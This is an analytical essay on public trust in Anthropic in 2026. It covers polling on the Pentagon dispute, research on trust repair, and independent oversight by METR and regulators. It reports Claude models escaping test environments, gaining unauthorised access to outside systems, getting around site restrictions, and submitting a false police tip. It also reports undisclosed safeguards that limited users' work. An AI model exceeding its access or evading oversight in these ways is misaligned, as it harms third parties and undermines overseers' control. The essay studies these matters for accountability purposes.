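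People can side with Anthropic without trusting it. In ITIF's poll, most people wanted AI companies to be free to set limits, but few trusted the companies most to make decisions about AI. People can want a company to be able to say no to the government without thinking it has good judgement. This seems especially likely given Laughlin's finding that Americans distrust the federal government's use of AI even more than the companies' use of it. Many people also agreed with Anthropic's conditions before they were asked about the company. About 79% wanted a human to make the final decision on any lethal force, with no difference between the political parties.

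### Whether trust in Anthropic lasted

Morning Consult's tracking is the best evidence on lasting trust. Laughlin reported that in the year to April 2026, net trust rose by 1.4 points for Anthropic and fell by 2.2 points for OpenAI. These are the directions we would expect if the dispute had helped Anthropic and hurt OpenAI.

The size is not convincing. With 17% trusting Anthropic, 9% distrusting it and the largest sample Morning Consult uses, the margin of error on its change is about

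$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times(0.17+0.09-0.08^2)}{5{,}000}}\approx0.020$$

or 2 points, so the rise could be chance. The two companies moved apart by 3.6 points. Combining Anthropic's margin with the 2.9 points for OpenAI gives

$$\sqrt{2.0^2+2.9^2}\approx3.5$$

which puts the difference right at the edge of what sampling error could produce, before any allowance for weighting or smaller samples. Apple Intelligence gained 1.2 points over the same year without defying anyone. Ten of the twelve months had also passed before the refusal.

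The dispute could still have had a real effect that these figures don't show. In March and April, just after the President had denounced the company, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic. If net trust had risen by 10 points among the 12% who had heard a lot about the dispute, and stayed the same among everyone else, the national figure would have risen by only 1.2 points. The tracking is therefore consistent with either no effect or a large effect on a small, attentive group. Monthly figures for January to April, broken down by how much people had heard, would make it much easier to tell which it was.

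The Harris Poll's reputation ranking put Anthropic 15th of 100 companies in 2026, against 68th for OpenAI. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon dispute helped Anthropic, because Harris collected its ratings from 13 February to 3 March, and only six of those 19 days fell on or after Amodei's public refusal. If the interviews were spread evenly, about two-thirds of the people rated Anthropic before the refusal. That timing might also explain why Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats, when Change Research found the parties so far apart on the dispute a week later. If the dispute changed how partisans see the company, that gap should be much wider in next year's ranking.

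By contrast, a CNBC survey in August 2026 found that about three-quarters of young adults distrusted Anthropic's chief executive. That is close to the 74% of all Americans who told Quinnipiac the following month that they distrusted the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that young people did not see Amodei as an exception. But the surveys asked different questions of different groups, and many of CNBC's respondents may have known little about him and answered from their feelings about technology executives or AI. Several months had also passed since the refusal, and Anthropic had admitted that summer that its models had escaped from test environments. The finding makes it hard to argue that young people trusted Amodei by August, but the stand may still have won their trust in March.

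### The pledge that changed in the same week

On 24 February, the day Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic's new safety framework took effect without the firm promise to pause training. Digiday noted the contrast and concluded that the public was responding to "the fight it can see" rather than to the details of the framework.

It makes sense that the refusal would attract more attention than the change to the framework. People could have a view on autonomous weapons or government spying without learning anything new, while the old pledge was about thresholds and safeguards for models that did not exist yet. The dispute over the refusal had a deadline and gave each side someone to blame. The President attacked the refusal on social media, and nobody with a comparable audience attacked the change to the framework. People could also respond to the dispute easily, by deleting one app and installing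 another. Someone upset about the weaker pledge had no obvious alternative, since other leading developers offered no firmer promise.

Still, the claim that people ignored the pledge is based on impressions. Newspapers and technology sites did cover it, and there seems to be no published poll about it. The refusal's effect is also harder to measure because both events happened in the same week. If news of the weaker pledge reduced trust in Anthropic, the download and sentiment figures reflect both events and understate the benefit of the refusal.

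Anthropic's handling of its pledge to pause drew less attention than its refusal of the Pentagon, but it may matter more for judging the company's stewardship. The refusal showed that Anthropic would lose a customer over what the customer might do with its model. The pledge was a promise to fall behind its competitors if its own safeguards were not ready. A company could be admirably firm with a customer and still give way on such a pledge, and Anthropic arguably did both that week. People who downloaded Claude because they believed the company keeps its word had seen only how it responded to the Pentagon.

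### Integrity, marketing or both

The Pentagon accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity, and the company did speak publicly often. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of surveillance and autonomous weapons in January, discussed them with the New York Times on 12 February and announced the refusal himself. Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI developer, so it would have looked foolish if it had dropped its best-known limits under pressure.

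But Anthropic's private conduct was consistent with its public position. The two limits had been in its terms for the military throughout, and the department had granted the company a top-secret clearance while they were in force. Amodei began defending them in emails to Michael in December, before there was a public audience, and explained them in terms of what Claude could and could not do reliably. Both men complained in those emails about the noise in the press. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the long private negotiations as staid and respectful. Anthropic also gave up most of its other restrictions and offered to help find its replacement, which it would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted a public fight.

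According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. They had little to gain from helping a competitor, so their support is evidence that people who know the industry thought the punishment was wrong. It does not show that they would trust Anthropic with the technology.

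The stand was probably both sincere and good for business. The motive matters to anyone who has to predict what the company will do next, although it would not matter on Hawley's view. Unlike a company that is only protecting its reputation, one that believes in its limits will keep them when nobody is watching or customers stop caring. By September, when Anthropic said it remained confident in its position, outsiders could hardly tell the two motives apart, because giving way would by then have been humiliating as well as unprincipled. The emails from December are therefore better evidence of the motive.

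Republicans and Democrats could also agree on all these facts and still disagree about Anthropic's integrity, because they may not find the same principles acceptable. One Republican told Change Research that Anthropic was like a fork maker telling people they may not use its forks right-handed. To someone who believes a military supplier should not set terms for the military, Anthropic's firmness is a reason to trust it less.

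## How companies try to win trust back

An AI developer that has lost people's trust can apologise, publish its failures, ask the public what it wants, or let outsiders check its conduct. Researchers know most about apologies, although an apology gives outsiders less to check than the other options do.

### Experiments on apology and denial

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), participants watched a video of a job interview with an accountant accused by a previous employer of filing an incorrect tax return. In one version the accountant had not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence, and in the other the accountant had deliberately broken the rules to please a client, a failure of integrity. The accountant then either apologised or denied the accusation, and participants rated how much they trusted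 the accountant and whether they would hire them.

An apology worked better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, and a denial worked better when it was about integrity. The usual explanation is that people expect even capable people to make mistakes sometimes, so admitting one does little harm and the promise to improve is believable. But most people think that only a dishonest person cheats, so they take an admission of cheating as proof of dishonesty.

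In a second experiment, participants also learned whether the accountant was in fact guilty. If the evidence showed guilt, accountants who had apologised kept more trust than those who had denied it. A company that cares only about its image therefore has to guess whether the truth will come out. Let *D* be the trust it keeps after a denial that nobody disproves, *d* the trust it keeps after a denial that somebody does disprove, and *A* the trust it keeps after an apology. If the chance of exposure is *q*, denial pays only when

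$$(1-q)D+qd>A,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{D-A}{D-d}$$

With invented values of 60 for *D*, 20 for *d* and 50 for *A*, denial is the company's better option as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. Reporters, whistleblowers and outside testers raise that chance, which makes owning up more attractive even to a cynical company.

Kim, Dirks and colleagues found in 2006 that an apology for a failure of integrity worked better if it put part of the blame on outside pressures. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues found in 2007 that declining to comment worked poorly after either kind of failure. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow had people play repeated rounds of a game in which a partner could return money or keep it. Partners who had only been selfish could win trust back by behaving well for long enough, but those who had also lied never fully recovered it, even if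 they apologised and promised to change.

Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, argued that an organisation cannot repair trust as a person does, because its failures usually come from its incentives, culture and procedures as well as from individuals. They proposed four stages: an immediate response, a diagnosis of what went wrong, reforms, and an evaluation of whether they worked. In their view, the reforms have to restrain future misconduct and show competence, good will and integrity. They built their theory from earlier research and did not test it in the paper, which is mainly about employees' trust in their employer.

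These findings apply only partly to AI companies. Participants in the accountant study judged one stranger on one accusation within minutes, whereas people judge an AI developer over years, through news about many incidents. Most Americans have no opinion of some developers. An AI incident also tends to mix the two kinds of failure. If a model breaks out of a test, that shows a lack of competence at the company, but hiding the escape is a failure of integrity. Companies have a reason to describe failures of integrity as failures of competence. When Sam Altman apologized for OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, he presented the matter as poor oversight.

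The experiments also measured trust, not whether anyone deserved it. A dishonest company could use them as a guide to what to say.

### Apologies

An apology can justify some trust if the company says what it did wrong and makes a change that people can see. In June 2026 users discovered that Anthropic had built hidden safeguards into Claude Fable 5 that limited its help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company first defended the restriction, then said in a statement that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and decided to make the safeguards visible. In a longer version of the statement, quoted by Willison, the company acknowledged that users should be able to see what safeguards exist and why.

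Users can partly check that change themselves, because a visible refusal shows that a safeguard has acted. They still cannot rule out other limits that nobody has noticed. Calling the decision a "tradeoff" also makes it sound like an error of judgement, when the complaint was that Anthropic had concealed something from paying customers. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways that made it worse. Each further apology for secrecy should persuade people less, since the first was supposed to mean that the company had learned.

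### Publishing failures

A company that reports its own failures gives outsiders facts they could not otherwise get. There is some evidence that this also helps its reputation. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (*Stealing Thunder*, 2005) found in an experiment that people considered an organisation more credible if it revealed a crisis itself than if somebody else revealed it first.

Some of Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 went further than good publicity required. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and described them as closer to operational failures. It suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. On 9 September, after further analysis, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that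 it was on the real internet, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It also admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Anthropic had also corrected a risk rating. It had left its bioweapons filters off on platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, but it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also said it was now more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Drawing attention to a one-word change in an old report suggests that the company cared about more than its image.

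Disclosure fails to win back trust when the company controls what is released and when. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic searched its records in July only after OpenAI revealed that its models had breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed an incident from January, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders have to take that result on trust, but they have more reason to believe it because Anthropic had just published its own mistake.

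### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic published another report of this kind, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described cases in which Claude had overstepped on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and worked around access restrictions. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and the behaviour was much less severe than in the summer's incidents.

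In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form there suggesting it might know something about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site, rather than Anthropic's safeguards, therefore kept the harm small.

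Anthropic told the police on 7 October, two days before it published the report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", The Business Times reported. In *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, Landymore (2026) also stressed the delay.

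Between the tip and the notification there were in fact 81 days, and what they show about Anthropic depends on how they divide:

$$81\ \text{days}=\text{time to notice the tip}+\text{time to tell the police}$$

The published accounts do not show when Anthropic first noticed the tip. If it noticed in early October and called the police within days, the delay was a monitoring failure, but if it noticed in July and waited, it was dishonest, or at least inconsiderate to the police. Aviation also distinguishes late discovery from late reporting. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it to a confidential system run by NASA within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it. Anthropic could address the suspicion that it knew in July and waited by publishing the date when an employee or a monitoring system first flagged the tip.

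The disclosure is still evidence of honesty. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and the record was among their spam, so silence would probably have worked. The company was also about six weeks from selling shares to the public. But silence had become riskier than a year earlier, because Anthropic had agreed in September to give METR wide access to its records and staff, and investors can sue over problems a company hides before a share sale. On the available evidence, Anthropic was honest about what had happened but disclosed it late.

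Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It briefed the White House on the government cases and notified each agency. The reasons for discretion are good, but the public has only Anthropic's word that the impact was minimal, except in Philadelphia, where the police chose to speak.

The company also said it was changing how it trains Claude, and it cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Cutting off access is more convincing than a promise to do better, because a model without a connection cannot submit a form. However, tests on a simulated web may reveal less about how Claude behaves on the real one. The suspension also covers only evaluations, while some of the incidents occurred when Anthropic's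 own staff were using Claude for other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, had already described a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. Shutting off the web altogether suggests that the company did not want to depend on such monitors alone.

No published survey seems to have measured whether the report raised or lowered trust in Anthropic. Quinnipiac released its poll on 30 September, too early to capture any effect, and even a later national poll would probably have missed one. A better test would be an experiment in which randomly assigned groups read about the same incident with one detail changed: the company reports it within a week, the company reports it after 81 days, or a newspaper uncovers it. Comparing the groups would show how much less credit for honesty a company gets when it reports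 late.

### Asking the public

Public consultation could show good will if people can trace their input to something the company did. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. One principle, on accessibility for people with disabilities, later went into the rules for the Claude 3 models, a modest change that outsiders can check.

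Most consultation gives outsiders little evidence of whether a company will act on what it hears. Anthropic learned a great deal about what people want from its national survey and its interviews with 81,000 Claude users, but neither commits the company to anything. When it announced the survey results alongside its own policy proposals, it mentioned no proposal on legal liability, the measure respondents had chosen most often. Consultation fails when a company can pick the answers that suit it and outsiders can't tell whether the other answers made any difference.

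### Letting outsiders test

Independent testing could justify more trust because someone outside the company examines the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with live internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so nobody had to rely on Anthropic to hear about the problem. But the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, so a tester can also be partly responsible for the harm a test causes.

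Testers inside a company can see more than those outside it. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. It said evaluators needed to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Сизов (2026) reported in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers received company laptops and desks. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish, but can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data.

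Earlier terms for reviewers were weaker. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would not have seen it and could not have known what it said.

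METR had far more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason for a company worried about a race. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations.

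The terms may also differ from those announced in October. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the few narrow categories in the October terms. Perhaps a separate agreement covered this assessment. Readers of future METR reports will need to check which rule applied.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre which also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. The promise not to veto publication answers part of the criticism, but not the point about authority,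 because METR can describe a danger but cannot order Anthropic to stop training a model. Its initial agreement to investigate the summer's incidents ran for only eight weeks unless both sides extended it.

METR has also said previously that it did not claim to be an auditor. But Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing records for METR to read, so outside testing had an effect before METR published anything.

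### Directors, courts and regulators

Unlike METR, outside directors and trustees have legal power over the company. OpenAI's Foundation can veto a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of its directors. Outsiders can check who holds these posts and what powers the documents give them, but usually not how they use those powers, because a board that blocks a risky plan in private looks much like one that never blocks anything. Publishing a yearly list of the decisions that directors and trustees changed or refused, with commercial secrets removed, would help outsiders tell the two apart.

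Legal liability works even if no one at the company means well. People who are harmed can sue, and the court can make the company hand over evidence. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The case shows that courts can make an AI developer pay, though a settlement ends a case before the public has heard all the evidence at trial.

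What a company expects to pay for a danger is roughly

$$p\times s\times\min(H,W)$$

where *p* is the chance of the harm, *s* the chance that victims sue and win, *H* the damage and *W* the most the company could pay. Liability gives a company little reason to prevent events like the Philadelphia tip, because *H* was close to zero and nobody would sue over a form in a spam folder. It also gives too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because *W* is limited. Between these extremes it can work well, provided that victims can prove which model harmed them and how.

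Regulation gives outsiders the most to check, because officials can demand information, set standards before any harm occurs and stop a release. California's SB 53, for instance, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Regulation fails if officials depend on the company for their understanding of the product. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about software involved in the crashes. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests could be deceived in the same way.

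### What the public asks for

Americans mostly ask for measures that a company cannot provide by itself. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, for example, 86% supported independent safety standards, even if that meant slower development, and 9% opposed them. Offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

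Anthropic's survey asked people to pick the three things that would best ensure that AI benefits humanity.

| Measure | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Holding AI companies legally liable for harm | 47% |
| Putting safety before growth | 44% |
| Independent watchdogs with real power | 29% |
| Slowing AI development for safety | 27% |

The 29% support for watchdogs is consistent with Quinnipiac's result, because people could pick only three measures and someone who wants all of them could easily rank watchdogs fourth. Many people may also have picked liability because it is familiar and they can imagine suing a company that has hurt them.

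Nearly three times as many respondents trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI as trusted AI companies, but the experts' share was still only 43%. The word "independent" may have raised that figure, and a named organisation that shares a building with AI developers' staff might score lower. The October disclosure satisfied none of these demands directly. It gave experts and courts information they could use, as O'Neill would recommend, but Anthropic still decided what to reveal.

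### Whether it is only public relations

Critics suspect that these efforts are meant to improve the companies' image. When Anthropic dropped its firm pledge to pause, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was abandoning a "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. She also argued that its policies had always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the errors and misuse of existing chatbots. Gyges writes that presenting the METR arrangement as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

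The suspicion is reasonable, since safety is part of what Anthropic sells. But an act can be good publicity and still reveal something about the company. Outsiders can test it by asking what the company could no longer hide or undo afterwards. A survey of public opinion does very poorly on this test. The corrected risk rating does better because critics can now quote it against the company. METR's right to publish without a veto does better still, for as long as the agreement lasts, and a law would do best.

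Defenders reply that a company's motives hardly matter if outside inspectors would discover a dangerous model, because people can then rely on the inspectors instead of the chief executive's character. This argument has a lot of merit, but people still have to trust that the inspectors are competent and independent, and the inspectors have to trust that employees are showing them the right records. Readers of METR's November assessment, for example, cannot see most of the key evidence and must rely on people who can.

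The reply also leaves Gyges's worry about evasion unanswered. A voluntary check could persuade legislators that they don't need to pass a law, and the company could then end the check. Anthropic has called for binding rules, which is evidence that it isn't trying to avoid them. That evidence would be stronger if it kept supporting such rules when a specific bill threatened to delay one of its models.

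### Do rules raise trust or replace it?

Experiments suggest that compulsory rules may do little for a company's reputation even when they improve its behaviour. *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (Malhotra and Murnighan, 2002) found that binding contracts made players in a game cooperate. But when the researchers removed the contracts, trust dropped, because players had credited the contracts rather than their partners for the good behaviour. *Restoring Trustworthiness after Adverse Events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005) found that people thought better of an organisation that volunteered for monitoring and penalties, but imposing them did not have the same effect.

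An AI developer earns the most trust by accepting checks voluntarily, but voluntary checks give the public the least assurance because the company can withdraw. One solution is to accept a check voluntarily and then make it hard to reverse, for example by signing a multi-year contract that only the evaluator can end.

Both the industry and the government inspect American nuclear plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run the plants set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends experienced staff to examine each plant and gives the company a confidential grade, which affects what it pays for insurance. The federal regulator also stations its own inspectors at every plant. They can go where they like, the company cannot dismiss them, and the regulator moves them after a few years so that they do not grow too close to the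 staff. In 1987 the regulator ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after discovering that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Nuclear inspectors are similar, in that all three groups are outsiders who work on site and see what employees see. But METR cannot shut anything down, and Anthropic invited it and can let the agreement lapse, whereas a nuclear operator cannot send its inspectors away.

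Stricter rules have not reliably restored public trust. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a Japanese parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, regulators and the operator. Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012 and tightened its safety standards the next year. Yet Asahi Shimbun polls did not find a majority in favour of restarting reactors until February 2023, when 51% supported it and 42% opposed it. Energy prices had risen sharply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the shift may have been due more to electricity bills than to trust in the regulator or the operators.

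In a smaller study, described in Paul Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), students said how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news generally mattered much more than good news. The only positive event with a substantial effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Students' reactions to imaginary news are weak evidence about the wider public, but they fit the surveys on AI, in which people want somebody outside the companies to have real power.

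AI regulators would also face the problem that developers and evaluators have no broad agreement on how to tell whether a model is safe. Nuclear inspectors mostly avoid this problem because engineers largely agree on how to measure the pressure in a reactor and what pressure is too high. Anthropic's own tests did not predict the incidents of 2026, and METR could not settle on a single interpretation of much of what it saw inside the company. Legislators could require independent standards soon, as most Americans want, but a model could pass today's tests and still behave badly on a real website.
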